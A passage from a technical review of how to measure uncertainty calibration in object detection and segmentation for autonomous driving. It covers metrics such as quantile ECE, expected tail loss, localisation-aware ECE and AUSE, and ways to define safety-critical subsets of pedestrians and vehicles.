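$$\mathrm{cov}_g(\tau) = \frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{i\in g}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\,|z_i|\le q_\tau\,\bigr]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $q_\tau$ is 1.645 for a 90% interval. Thetis' *Uncertainty consistency (calibration)*, the documentation of a tool for assessing AI models, takes the absolute difference between this share and $\tau$, which loses the direction. *Uncertainty calibration in Bayesian M/EEG source imaging* (2026), a paper on locating brain activity, keeps it. The paper compares intended and observed coverage at many levels and reports the largest shortfall and the largest excess separately.

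The mean squared normalised residual on the subset is

$$\overline{z^2_g} = \frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{i\in g} z_i^2$$

with a target of 1. It is the form that *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (2024) prefers for data split into subsets. A value above 1 can have two causes. If a detector places pedestrians at night one predicted standard deviation too far away on average, and the scatter around that shift is as large as predicted, the mean square is 1 + 1 = 2. Reporting the plain mean of the residuals as well separates a systematic shift from too much scatter.

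The negative log-likelihood is a poor choice for comparing calibration on a subset with calibration on its complement. It depends on the logarithm of the predicted standard deviation as well as the residuals, so it is higher where the task is harder. If position errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 metres for near objects and 1 metre for far ones, and the model predicts both correctly, the average negative log-likelihood is still 1.6 higher for the far objects.

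Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2020), in *Wasserstein Dropout*, use a version of the ECE based on quantiles. If the predicted normal distributions are right, a tenth of the residuals should fall below −1.28, another tenth between −1.28 and −0.84, and so on. With $B$ such bins, and a share $p_{b,g}$ of the subset's residuals in bin $b$, the measure is

$$\mathrm{ECE}^{\mathrm{quant}}_g = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\Bigl|\,p_{b,g} - \frac{1}{B}\Bigr|$$

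This measure has an upper limit. When the predicted standard deviations are far too small, nearly all the residuals fall in the two outermost bins, and reducing the standard deviations further hardly changes the share in each bin. With ten bins, the value approaches 1.6.

For this reason, Sicking and colleagues add a Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, which is the average distance the residuals would have to move to form a standard normal distribution. To compute it on a subset, the evaluator sorts the residuals, pairs each with the value expected at that rank in a normal sample of the same size, and averages the absolute differences.

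The following values are for a large subset with normally distributed errors and no systematic shift:

| Actual errors compared with predicted standard deviation | Coverage of 90% intervals | Quantile ECE, ten bins | Wasserstein distance | Mean squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 99.9% | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Equal | 90% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Twice | 59% | 0.64 | 0.80 | 4 |
| Ten times | 13% | 1.40 | 7.2 | 100 |
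| A hundred times | 1.3% | 1.58 | 79 | 10,000 |

The quantile ECE is almost the same whether the standard deviations are double or half what they should be, and it barely differs between errors ten times and a hundred times the predicted size. The Wasserstein distance grows in proportion to the errors. It also doesn't show whether the uncertainty is too high or too low, but overestimated uncertainty alone cannot raise it above 0.80 under these conditions. The paper gives this limit as 1, which would be correct for a related distance that squares the differences. The mean squared residual shows both the direction and the size of the miscalibration, although it is more sensitive to a few extreme cases.

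The difference also occurs in practice. Sicking and colleagues trained networks that output their own standard deviation on 14 standard tabular datasets. On the abalone dataset, the networks' quantile ECE was 0.25, among the lowest of the nine methods compared, but their Wasserstein distance was 31 million, presumably because a few predicted standard deviations were close to zero. Sicking and colleagues mention that filtering out extreme outliers could make the distance more stable. In a safety evaluation, that would remove the cases that matter, so an evaluator who does it should report how many cases they removed and why.

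### Expected tail loss

Sicking and colleagues also proposed a measure for the worst cases. They take the absolute normalised residuals of a test set, find the value that 99% of them do not exceed, and average the residuals above it. This average is the expected tail loss, a concept from finance. If the residuals follow a standard normal distribution, the cut-off is 2.58 and the tail loss is 2.89.

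They used it to test their own method, Wasserstein dropout. Ordinary dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons, so repeated runs of one network give slightly different answers. Their spread serves as the predicted standard deviation. Ordinary training pulls the answers towards the same target, which keeps the spread small even where the data are noisy. Wasserstein dropout adds a penalty when the spread is small compared with the error.

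The researchers computed the tail loss only for the three methods with the lowest average quantile ECE. One rival combines dropout with a network that outputs its own standard deviation, and the other is a deep ensemble, here five such networks whose predictions are averaged. Each figure below is a mean over 110 trained models on 15 datasets:

| Test data | Wasserstein dropout | Standard deviation output with dropout | Deep ensemble |
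|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 4.68 | 6.24 | 7.77 |
| Range of inputs left out of training | 5.93 | 8.62 | 9.78 |
| Range of true values left out of training | 7.28 | 44.00 | 86.79 |

None of the methods came close to 2.89, even on a random split. The deep ensemble had a slightly better average quantile ECE than dropout (0.515 versus 0.565), but a worse tail. The large residuals also came with large errors on average, so they were not just small errors divided by even smaller standard deviations.

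The same pattern appeared in SqueezeDet, a small object detector, on the KITTI driving images. The tail loss on the test images was 42.1 with ordinary dropout and 18.2 with Wasserstein dropout. The box positions were about equally accurate, with typical errors of 14.7 and 14.5 pixels, so the improvement came from the predicted standard deviations. Even with Wasserstein dropout, errors in the worst 1% of cases averaged 18 times the predicted standard deviation. These figures exclude predicted boxes that hardly overlapped a labelled object, so the tail omits the worst misplacements.

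Sicking and colleagues then trained a detector on each of six driving datasets and tested it on the other five. They reported the quantile ECE, the negative log-likelihood and the Wasserstein distance for these transfers, but not the tail loss. Wasserstein dropout generally gave the lower quantile ECE. Detectors transferred unusually badly both to and from NightOwls, which contains only night images, while the other datasets contain mostly daytime images.

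Results were more mixed on artificially blurred or noisy images. Wasserstein dropout had the lower quantile ECE in nine of twelve comparisons, but it was slightly worse on both versions of KITTI, the dataset where its published improvement in tail loss was clearest.

### A tail compared with a subset defined in advance

NightOwls is in effect a subset defined in advance, because an image belongs to it if it was taken at night, regardless of the detector's output. The tail consists of the cases that turned out worst, so it contains different objects for different detectors. Even a perfectly calibrated detector has a tail.

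Examining the tail can reveal a problem that nobody thought to look for. In the earlier example, errors were three times the predicted standard deviation in a critical 2% of cases, and the mean squared residual of the whole test set was exactly 1. The expected tail loss is about 4.0, well above 2.89, and about 72% of the cases in the tail are critical.

However, a tail loss of 4.0 does not show which predicted standard deviations are wrong, or whether any are. The loss is also about 4.0 if every standard deviation is correct but the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values than a normal one. The mean squared residual on the critical cases distinguishes the two situations, since it is 9 in the first and 1 in the second. The tail also contains only about 36% of the critical cases.

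*Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (2022) describes both ways of dividing test data, by scene content and by how well the uncertainty fits the error. Dividing by fit requires a measure defined for each output, such as a normalised residual, which rules out the ECE. The paper suggests using the badly fitting cases as hints for generating critical test scenarios. If many of these cases show cyclists at dusk, for example, the evaluator can make that a membership rule. The evaluator should then compute the subset's calibration on new recordings, because large errors in the old ones led to the choice of rule.

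## What changes for object detection and segmentation?

An image classifier gives one answer per image, which is correct if it matches the label. A detector gives a varying number of boxes per image and doesn't indicate which real object, if any, each box corresponds to. An evaluator therefore has to decide which boxes to count and which of those are correct before computing any calibration measure.

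### Matching boxes to objects

The usual criterion for a match is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and labelled boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1. *LFA* (2026), a paper on detecting a detector's errors while it runs, describes the common procedure, which pairs each detection with the labelled object of the same class that it overlaps most, if the IoU is at least 0.5. Each object can be paired only once. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) sets out the standard terms. A paired detection is a true positive, an unpaired detection is a false positive (false alarm), and an unpaired object is a false negative (missed object).

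Object detection has no usable count of true negatives because, as Lane points out, nobody can say how many non-objects an empty image contains. Evaluators therefore replace accuracy with precision, the share of detections that are true positives. The "accuracy" of the detections in the earlier examples was precision.

The overlap threshold affects small boxes most. If a predicted box has the right size but sits 2 pixels too far to the side and 1 pixel too high, its IoU is 0.87 for an object 32 pixels wide and 96 high. For a person 4 pixels wide and 12 high, the same shift gives 0.30, so the detection counts as a false alarm and the person as missed. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, studied this effect in thermal images taken from drones. They propose a score that, for boxes of equal size, depends only on the distance $d$ between the centres in pixels:

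$$\exp(-d/15.6)$$

Both boxes in the example score 0.87. Among detections with an IoU below 0.5 and no other object competing for them, 83.8% scored above 0.5. But that IoU threshold is lenient, allowing the centres to be 10.8 pixels apart, almost three times the width of the smallest people. Even so, a subset of distant pedestrians can look overconfident because the matching rule is harsher on small boxes. An evaluator can check for this by repeating the measurement with a lower IoU threshold or a limit on the distance in metres.

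### Detection ECE and localisation-aware ECE

The detection ECE is the ordinary ECE with precision in place of accuracy. *Confidence Calibration for Object Detection and Segmentation* (Küppers, Haselhoff and colleagues, 2022) also bins detections by the position and size of the predicted box, which makes the measure a weighted average over many small subsets, such as "confidence around 0.8, left edge of the image". The paper illustrates the need for this with artificial data that are well calibrated in the centre of the image and increasingly miscalibrated towards the edges. A correction that ignores position improves the ordinary ECE but makes calibration in the centre worse. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020), which introduced the measure, reports an ordinary ECE of 1.1% for this correction and 2.2% for one that uses position, although the latter fits the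 individual regions better.

Detection ECE treats a box that barely passes the IoU threshold and a perfect one alike. In 2023, Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, proposed the localisation-aware ECE, which compares confidence with precision multiplied by the average IoU of the true positives. They compute it for each of $K$ classes and average the results, so that common classes do not dominate. With $N^c$ detections of class $c$, of which $n_b^c$ fall in bin $b$,

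$$\mathrm{LaECE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\sum_b \frac{n_b^c}{N^c}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}_b^c - \mathrm{prec}_b^c \times \overline{\mathrm{IoU}}{}_b^c\bigr|$$

If the detections in a bin have a mean confidence of 0.80 and a precision of 0.80, the gap in the detection ECE is zero. The localisation-aware version multiplies precision by the average IoU of the true positives, so if that average is 0.75, the gap is 0.80 − (0.80 × 0.75) = 0.20.

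A later variant, LaECE₀, drops the IoU threshold and compares confidence with average IoU, which is zero for boxes that overlap no object. A box with an IoU of 0.48 around a car should have a confidence of 0.48, whereas under both other measures its confidence should be 0 if the threshold is 0.5.

These measures quantify different things. If a detector is calibrated by LaECE₀, a confidence of 0.6 can mean that a pedestrian is certainly there but the box fits poorly. A planner would be wrong to interpret it as a 40% chance that the road is clear. For braking decisions, it seems better to use detection ECE with a low IoU threshold to check the probability that an object is present, and to check the uncertainty of its position separately with coverage.

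### Which boxes to count

A detector's raw output usually contains several boxes around the same object. If three boxes with confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 surround one pedestrian, only one can be a true positive, so precision is 0.33 while mean confidence is 0.63. Duplicate removal, also called non-maximum suppression, keeps the most confident box and deletes others that overlap it heavily. This leaves one correct detection at 0.9 and removes the apparent overconfidence. The same step can also delete the correct box of a second pedestrian standing close behind the first, which excludes that box from the ECE.

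Many detectors then keep a fixed number of boxes per image, often the 100 most confident. Oksuz and colleagues found that one detector produced an average of 86.4 boxes per image on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, where the average image had 7.3 objects. Most of the surplus boxes had low confidence. To test their influence, they added one-pixel dummy boxes with a confidence of zero. The localisation-aware ECE fell, even though the detector had not improved.

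If 10 detections are overconfident by 0.20, adding 90 dummy boxes that correctly have zero confidence lowers the ECE from 0.20 to 0.02. This is dilution again, but it comes from the detector's settings rather than the mix of scenes.

A confidence cut-off removes such boxes, but the choice of cut-off can determine which detector looks best. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz et al., 2024) criticised the protocol that most studies of detector calibration then followed. Those studies computed the detection ECE on boxes with a confidence above 0.30, but average precision, the standard accuracy score, on the 100 most confident boxes per image, so the two figures described different sets of outputs. On COCO, the detector RS R-CNN had the worst detection ECE of five detectors at a cut-off of 0.30 and the best at 0.70. Cal-DETR, which is trained with a calibration term, beat a simple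 correction of an ordinary detector's confidences only at 0.30.

Kuzucu and colleagues found two more flaws in earlier comparisons that favoured Cal-DETR. First, earlier studies had fitted the competing corrections to data from a different source. One correction gave a detection ECE of 14.2% when fitted to other photographs, but 1.3% when fitted to COCO photographs. Cal-DETR's was 8.7%. Second, the earlier comparison on Cityscapes, a dataset of German street scenes, had used poorly trained detectors. With longer training on larger images, the ordinary detector's ECE fell from 13.8% to 2.9%, below Cal-DETR's 4.0%.

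Cal-DETR is a detection transformer, a detector that outputs a fixed number of boxes per image, typically several hundred. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024) examined which of these boxes can be trusted. During training, an algorithm pairs each labelled object with exactly one box, and the loss penalises all other boxes for any confidence that they contain an object. They proved that, for a single object, the loss is lowest when one box has a calibrated confidence and the rest have a confidence of zero. In tests on COCO, the unpaired boxes had confidences close to zero, but many still fitted an object well.

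A "person" box with low confidence could be a doubtful case, such as a person pictured on a billboard, or a suppressed box around an obvious pedestrian. Distinguishing the two requires labels, which a vehicle on the road doesn't have.

The proof assumes that the network can predict which box the algorithm will choose. If a box has only a probability $P$ of being chosen, the loss is lowest when its confidence in an object is

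$$\frac{P}{P + w(1-P)}$$

where $w$ is the reduced weight that training gives to boxes without an object, for example 0.1. With $P = 0.5$, the result is 0.91. A loss of this form thus encourages overconfidence where the pairing is uncertain, which Park and colleagues expect to happen when similar objects overlap, as people do in a crowd.

The evaluator also has to choose how to weight the detections. If each detection counts equally, an image with twenty detections has twenty times the influence of an image with one. For one of their detectors, Zhang and Su found an average difference between confidence and correctness of 0.105 when weighting all detections equally and about 0.081 when weighting all images equally. They did not use bins, so even a calibrated detector would score above zero, but the choice of weights also affects a binned ECE.

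### False alarms and missed objects in a subset

A false alarm matches no labelled object, so it cannot be assigned to a subset based on the properties of labelled objects. Suppose a detector reports 100 pedestrians near the vehicle's path, each with a confidence of 0.80. If 70 are real and 30 are false alarms, precision is 0.70 and the signed gap (confidence minus precision) is +0.10. If the evaluator instead includes only detections matched to a labelled pedestrian near the path, the subset excludes all 30 false alarms. Precision is then 1, and the detector appears underconfident by 0.20.

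The membership rule should therefore use properties that every detection has, such as predicted class, position and size. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021), for example, measures calibration against the size of the predicted box. However, errors in those predictions move detections between subsets. If a pedestrian is 18 metres ahead but the detector predicts 25, a rule of "less than 20 metres ahead" excludes that detection. Conditions of the whole image, such as darkness, apply to every detection and do not depend on the detector's predictions. Missing labels are another problem. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found unlabelled objects in widely used datasets, and a correct detection of one would count as a false alarm.

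Missed objects have a known position and size, so it is easy to place them in a subset, but they have no confidence. A detector can miss most of the critical pedestrians and still look perfectly calibrated on them. Suppose there are 100 critical pedestrians, and a detector produces the following boxes in the critical area:

- 50 at a confidence of 0.9, of which 45 are correct
- 60 at 0.5, of which 18 are correct
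- 200 at 0.2, of which 20 are correct

Each correct box belongs to a different pedestrian, and the false alarms do not touch any pedestrian. The results depend on the cut-off:

| Cut-off | Boxes counted | Detection ECE | Pedestrians found | Object-level error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 310 | 0.103 | 83 | 0.35 |
| 0.3 | 110 | 0.109 | 63 | 0.42 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 0 | 45 | 0.55 |

At a cut-off of 0.7, the detection ECE is zero, although the detector misses 55 of the 100 pedestrians. Park and colleagues observed the same tendency in four detection transformers, whose detection ECE was lowest at cut-offs near 1. An evaluator who chose the cut-off by ECE would therefore keep hardly any boxes.

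The last column shows the object-level calibration error, which Park and colleagues propose as an alternative. For each labelled object, they average the class probabilities of all boxes that overlap it sufficiently and compute a Brier score from that average. A missed object gets a score of 1. The error is the average of these scores over the labelled objects, so the subset can be defined by the objects' labelled properties.

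This measure also has gaps. In the table, it is lowest without any cut-off because the 227 false alarms add nothing to it. Like any Brier score, it does not measure calibration alone. It also sums the squared errors over all classes, so a pedestrian detected as a cyclist with full confidence scores 2 while a missed pedestrian scores 1, even though the miss is more dangerous if the vehicle brakes for both classes.

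Another option is to count each missed object as an output with a confidence of zero, as *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023) does in its measures. Doing this for the ECE at the 0.7 cut-off adds 55 entries with a gap of −1 and raises the ECE from 0 to 55/105 = 0.52. The negative gap means that a missed pedestrian counts as underconfidence that someone is there, which is the same as overconfidence that the space is empty. A one-sided measure that counts only overconfident detections would therefore leave out every missed pedestrian.

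*Towards Safe, Real-Time Systems* (2022) describes the same dilemma for the Brier score. The score omits missed objects if it is computed over detections, and false alarms if it is computed over labelled objects. Computing it over both sets rewards a detector for adding low-confidence boxes in empty areas. The paper uses labelled objects as the least bad option. Reporting two figures seems clearer: the detection ECE on a subset defined by predicted properties, and the share of labelled critical objects that the detector found.

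Both figures should be computed with the vehicle's own confidence cut-off and duplicate removal. If its tracker receives boxes with a confidence of 0.2, those boxes belong in the measurement. If the vehicle discards everything below 0.7, the calibration of the discarded boxes doesn't matter, but the pedestrians in them count as missed.

### Probabilities for empty space

*Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* proposed in 2025 to have the model output a probability that any chosen region is free. Its network predicts an intensity $\lambda$ for every point of the image, the expected number of object centres per unit of area. If centres follow a Poisson process, in which they occur independently of one another, the probability that region $A$ contains none is

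$$P(\text{no centre in } A) = \exp\Bigl(-\int_A \lambda(\xi)\,d\xi\Bigr)$$

A region expected to contain 0.05 centres has a 95% probability of being free. A second version of the model also predicts the size of each box, so it can give the probability that no box reaches into the region.

This removes the problem of deciding what belongs to the subset. A region has a position whether or not anything is in it, and always has a predicted probability and an outcome. An evaluator could select the regions along the planned path and compute an ordinary ECE on them.

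The researchers instead tested 50 randomly placed rectangles in each Cityscapes image. For rectangles of 1,000 pixels, the ECE for object centres was 0.0029. A segmentation network with the same architecture had an ECE of 0.2245 when they multiplied its "road" probabilities over all the pixels in a rectangle. Multiplying treats the pixels as independent, and the product quickly becomes too small, since 1,000 pixels at 99.9% each give 37%.

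The contrast is less impressive than it looks, partly because the two models predicted different things. A rectangle on a building contains no object centre, but it is not road either. Random rectangles are also nearly always free of centres. In a two-megapixel image with 20 objects, about 1% of 1,000-pixel rectangles contain one, so a model that predicted "99% free" everywhere would have an ECE close to zero. The version that predicts whole boxes was tested on a harder task and had ECEs of 0.074 to 0.105 at the same rectangle size. It also detected objects less accurately than Faster R-CNN, an established detector, with a mean average precision of 49 to 55% compared with 59%. Testing rectangles on the planned path would be more informative than testing random ones.

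### Pixels that a segmentation model leaves unlabelled

Segmentation needs no matching if the model labels every pixel, since each pixel then has one output and one true class. Some models, however, label only the areas where they find something, and then the problem of missed objects returns. Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues, in *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026), tested a model of this kind for search-and-rescue robots. They compared simulated images of a disaster arena with photographs of the same arena built in reality:

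| | Simulated images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.448 | 0.035 |
| Accuracy on scored pixels | 54.0% | 98.5% |
| Share of pixels labelled | 6.0% | 1.0% |

The model seems far better calibrated in the real arena when measured by ECE, but the researchers call this an abstention artefact. The model labelled only a small part of each photograph, with confidences near 1, and the ECE ignored the rest. The researchers scored only pixels whose true class was grass, gravel or wood, so the real-world ECE was computed from about 218,000 pixels, or 0.3% of the pixels in 72 photographs.

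A second model in the study had to classify every image patch it received. Its ECE was 0.385 on simulated patches and 0.403 on real ones, so it showed no sign of improvement on real data. Argüello Ron and colleagues recommend reporting the share of pixels labelled, which they call emission coverage, next to the ECE. For a safety-critical subset, that share has to be calculated over the subset's own pixels, because a model could label 95% of a street scene and leave out most of the pedestrians.

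### Measuring each class separately

Even when a model labels every pixel, averaging calibration error over all pixels dilutes the errors on pedestrians, because large surfaces such as road have far more pixels. Computing the measure separately for each class helps, but the evaluator has to choose whether to group pixels by true or predicted class. If the model labels a pedestrian as road, grouping by predicted class puts those pixels in the much larger road group. Grouping by true class keeps them with the other pedestrian pixels, but the pedestrian group then leaves out road that the model mistook for a person.

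Size also matters within a class. An object at 10 metres covers about 16 times as many pixels as the same object at 40 metres, and a person half hidden behind a parked car may cover very few at any distance. If each pedestrian should count equally, the evaluator can average over each pedestrian's pixels first and then over pedestrians.

Dreissig, Piewak and Boedecker (2023), in *On the Calibration of Uncertainty Estimation in LiDAR-based Semantic Segmentation*, used sparsification curves to measure uncertainty class by class for a model that labels the points of a laser scan. To draw each curve, they ranked all points by uncertainty, removed the most uncertain ones step by step, and recomputed the class's IoU on the remaining points. For segmentation, the IoU is the number of points correctly assigned to the class divided by the number that belong to it or were assigned to it, so both missed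 and falsely labelled points lower it.

If the uncertainty is informative, removing the most uncertain points first also removes the errors first, and the curve rises. AUSE is the area between this curve and an "oracle" curve, which uses the labels to remove points in the best possible order. It is zero if the model's ranking is as good as the oracle's.

They trained the model once with an ordinary loss and once with a loss that gives rare classes more weight:

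| Class | IoU, ordinary loss | AUSE, ordinary loss | IoU, weighted loss | AUSE, weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Car | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Person | 0.29 | 2.90 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Bicycle | 0.21 | 2.60 | 0.38 | 1.58 |
| Bicyclist | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 1.88 |
| Motorcyclist | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The uncertainty was much less informative for people and bicycles than for cars and road. The average AUSE over all 19 classes, 1.23 with the ordinary loss, does not show how large these differences were. Weighting the loss improved the results for most of the rare classes but worsened them for a few others, such as fences.

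The AUSE values of zero for bicyclists and motorcyclists are misleading. With the ordinary loss, the model never recognised either class, so the IoU stayed at zero whichever points the researchers removed, and the two curves that the AUSE compares were identical. When the weighted loss enabled the model to recognise bicyclists, their AUSE rose from 0 to 1.88, which looks worse. Dreissig and colleagues therefore advise reading the AUSE together with the IoU.

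The comparison with the oracle is meant to separate the quality of the uncertainty estimates from the model's accuracy, but it only partly does. If the uncertainties were random, removing points would leave the IoU roughly unchanged. The oracle curve could then be at most 0.05 higher for road, where the IoU starts at 0.95, but up to 0.71 higher for people, where it starts at 0.29. Some of the difference between the classes therefore reflects the model's accuracy.

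AUSE, which the paper presents as a calibration measure, depends only on the order of the uncertainties. If a model gave its correct person points a confidence of 0.999 and its wrong ones 0.99, the ranking would be perfect and the AUSE would be zero, even though the model would be severely overconfident about every error. An evaluator still needs the signed gap or the ECE for the class to find underestimated uncertainty.

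## Which scenes and objects count as safety-critical?

*EPSM* (2025), a paper on scoring perception systems for safety, defines an object's criticality as the need to perceive it to avoid a safety-critical situation. This definition includes a pedestrian crossing in front of the vehicle but excludes a car 50 metres behind the vehicle that is driving the other way. Selecting a safety-critical subset requires a more exact rule, and Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026) note in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* that no standard provides one. Researchers have based rules on size in the image, stopping distance, relative motion and the reaction of a planner, and these rules select different objects.

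### Size and visibility in the image

The simplest rules need only the labelled boxes. CityPersons, a set of pedestrian labels for the Cityscapes images, has a "reasonable" subset on which most researchers compare pedestrian detectors. It contains the pedestrians whose boxes are at least 50 pixels high and at least 65% visible. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2022) shows an image in which this rule leaves out a pedestrian directly in front of the car. The visibility condition presumably excludes this pedestrian, since anyone that close is far taller than 50 pixels.

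Their replacement starts from the distance an automatic emergency brake needs:

$$d = d_s + d_v + \left\lceil \frac{v^2}{2\mu g} \right\rceil + \lceil v\,t \rceil$$

Here $d_s$ is a margin of 2 metres, and $d_v$ is the 4 metres from the rear axle to the front of the car. The speed $v$ is 8.33 metres per second (30 km/h), the friction coefficient $\mu$ is 0.3, as on a slippery road, $g$ is 9.81 m/s², and the processing time $t$ is 0.4 seconds. The brackets round up to whole metres, so the distance is 2 + 4 + 12 + 4 = 22 metres. In Cityscapes images, a person 1.7 metres tall at that distance is about 190 pixels high.

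Feifel and colleagues classify clearly visible pedestrians of at least 190 pixels as foreground and smaller ones as background. They judge visibility from pixel labels instead of boxes, which restores a pedestrian that the box-based method omitted. The validation images contain 348 foreground pedestrians, 1,269 background pedestrians and 932 pedestrians largely hidden by objects or other people.

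They then trained 44 detectors, 11 for each of four network designs, and averaged the share of missed pedestrians over nine false-alarm rates. In the last column, only "ghost" detections, those unrelated to any pedestrian, count as false alarms:

| Network design | "Reasonable" subset | Background | Foreground | Foreground, ghosts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 9.0% | 3.8% | 1.6% |
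| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 10.4% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 11.2% | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 12.4% | 4.5% | 1.9% |

The designs rank the same on the "reasonable" subset as on the background, which suggests that small, distant people dominate that subset. In the foreground, FPN-ResNet-50 moves from last place to second, although the confidence intervals overlap enough that this could be chance. MDLA-UP-34 falls from second place to last in the final column, and this is less likely to be chance because its interval lies entirely above that of CSP-ResNet-50. Feifel and colleagues measured rates of missed detections, not calibration, so their results show that the choice of subset can change how the designs rank, but not whether confidences are less well calibrated in the foreground.

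The rule still uses pixel height as a substitute for distance. A child 1.1 metres tall drops below 190 pixels at about 14 metres, well inside the stopping distance. The rule also treats a person on the pavement like one in the lane. It puts someone almost completely hidden behind a parked car in a separate category at any distance, even if they are about to step out.

### Speed, braking and path

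The 190-pixel limit applies to only one speed. At 50 km/h, the same formula gives 45 metres, or roughly 90 pixels, so many pedestrians classed as background would count as foreground in the same image.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, compute how hard the vehicle would have to brake. For an object at distance $R$ that the vehicle approaches with closing speed $\Delta v$, after a reaction time $t$, the required deceleration is

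$$a = \frac{\Delta v^2}{2\,(R - \Delta v\, t)}$$

if the object keeps its speed. For missed objects, they also allow for the object's own acceleration. They class a required deceleration below 2 m/s² as safe, 2 to 4 as moderate, 4 to 6 as critical and anything higher as imminent.

Suppose an image shows a pedestrian standing in the lane 20 metres ahead, and the reaction time is 0.3 seconds. At 30 km/h the vehicle has to brake at 2.0 m/s², at the edge of the safe class. At 50 km/h it needs 6.1 m/s², which counts as imminent. On a road with a friction coefficient of 0.3 the vehicle can brake at no more than 2.9 m/s², so at 50 km/h it would hit the pedestrian, while on a dry road with a coefficient of 0.8 it could still stop.

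The vehicle's planned path can change which objects are safety-critical. If the vehicle will turn into a side street before reaching a pedestrian ahead, that pedestrian is not safety-critical, but someone at the corner of the side street is. An evaluator therefore needs to know the vehicle's speed, its route and the road condition for each image.

The braking formula does not account for the vehicle's path, so Kaul and colleagues first test whether a collision is possible. Their main test estimates the area each vehicle could reach within five seconds and checks whether the areas overlap. It assumes up to 2 m/s² of sideways acceleration, so after five seconds each area extends about 26 metres to either side. The test classified 98% of the missed objects on nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore, as possible collisions. Among the missed cars that needed critical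 or imminent braking, about 90% were off the vehicle's path, and the typical sideways distance was over 20 metres.

A stricter test, which assumes that everyone keeps moving as before, let through only 2%, and the number of critical or imminent misses fell from 2,946 to 47. It can exclude real dangers, such as a cyclist about to swerve. Neither test uses lanes or a map. Kaul and colleagues recommend their scores for finding candidates to examine, not for certifying safety.

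Required braking also leaves out steering. In one nuScenes scene, an undetected car directly ahead required the maximum braking of 10 m/s², but a gentle lane change with a sideways acceleration of about 0.5 m/s² would also have avoided the car.

Kaul and colleagues score false alarms differently, by the speed the vehicle would lose braking for something that is not there. Scoring each type of error separately is useful for ranking failures, but not for defining a calibration subset, because it would mean selecting detections by whether they turned out to be correct. The braking formula itself avoids this problem if it uses each detection's predicted position and speed.

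### Distance, direction and relative speed

Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, give every object a criticality score between 0 and 1. The inputs are the positions and velocities of the vehicle and the object. Assuming that both velocities stay constant, they compute the current distance $d$, the closest distance $r$ at which the object will pass, and the time $\Delta t$ until it does. Each value becomes a score that falls from 1 to 0 at a chosen limit:

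$$\kappa_d = \max\Bigl(0,\; 1 - \frac{d^2}{D_{\max}^2}\Bigr)$$

The scores $\kappa_r$ and $\kappa_t$ have the same form with limits $R_{\max}$ and $T_{\max}$. The object's criticality is

$$\kappa = 1 - (1-\kappa_d)(1-\kappa_r)(1-\kappa_t)$$

For example, a car is 24 metres away and will pass at a distance of 10 metres in 4 seconds. If the limits are 30 metres for the current distance, 20 metres for the passing distance and 8 seconds for the time, the car's three scores are 0.36, 0.75 and 0.75, and its criticality is 1 − 0.64 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.96.

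That is high for a car that will stay 10 metres away. The formula works like an "or", so one high score is enough to make the result high. If the vehicle approaches a car 45 metres ahead in the same lane at 1 metre per second, that car gets the maximum score of 1 because the two are on a collision course, even though the vehicle has 45 seconds to react.

The model leaves out acceleration because errors in estimating it would add too much noise. A car driving ahead at exactly the vehicle's speed therefore gets zero for $\kappa_r$ and $\kappa_t$, and only its distance counts, even if it is about to brake hard. The model also leaves out object type. *EPSM* adds the severity of a possible collision as a separate factor.

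Ceccarelli and Montecchi compared nine car detectors on nuScenes, using 1,500 combinations of the three limits. The ranking differed from the ordinary one in 567 combinations when a detection had to lie within 0.5 metres of the car's true position, and in 1,425 when it could be up to 4 metres away. Both criticality and the choice of limits can change which detector looks best, and the data don't determine the limits. Ceccarelli and Montecchi recommend deriving them from the intended use, such as city or motorway driving.

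### Importance to a planner

Another approach is to let a planner determine which objects matter. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network to predict where a car will drive, given a map and the objects around it over the past two seconds. The output is a probability for each cell of a grid at each of several moments, up to four seconds ahead according to *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024). Their measure, the planning KL-divergence (PKL), compares the plan $p$ based on the labelled objects $o^*$ with the plan based on the detected objects $o$:

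$$\mathrm{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^*)\;\|\;p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o)\bigr)$$

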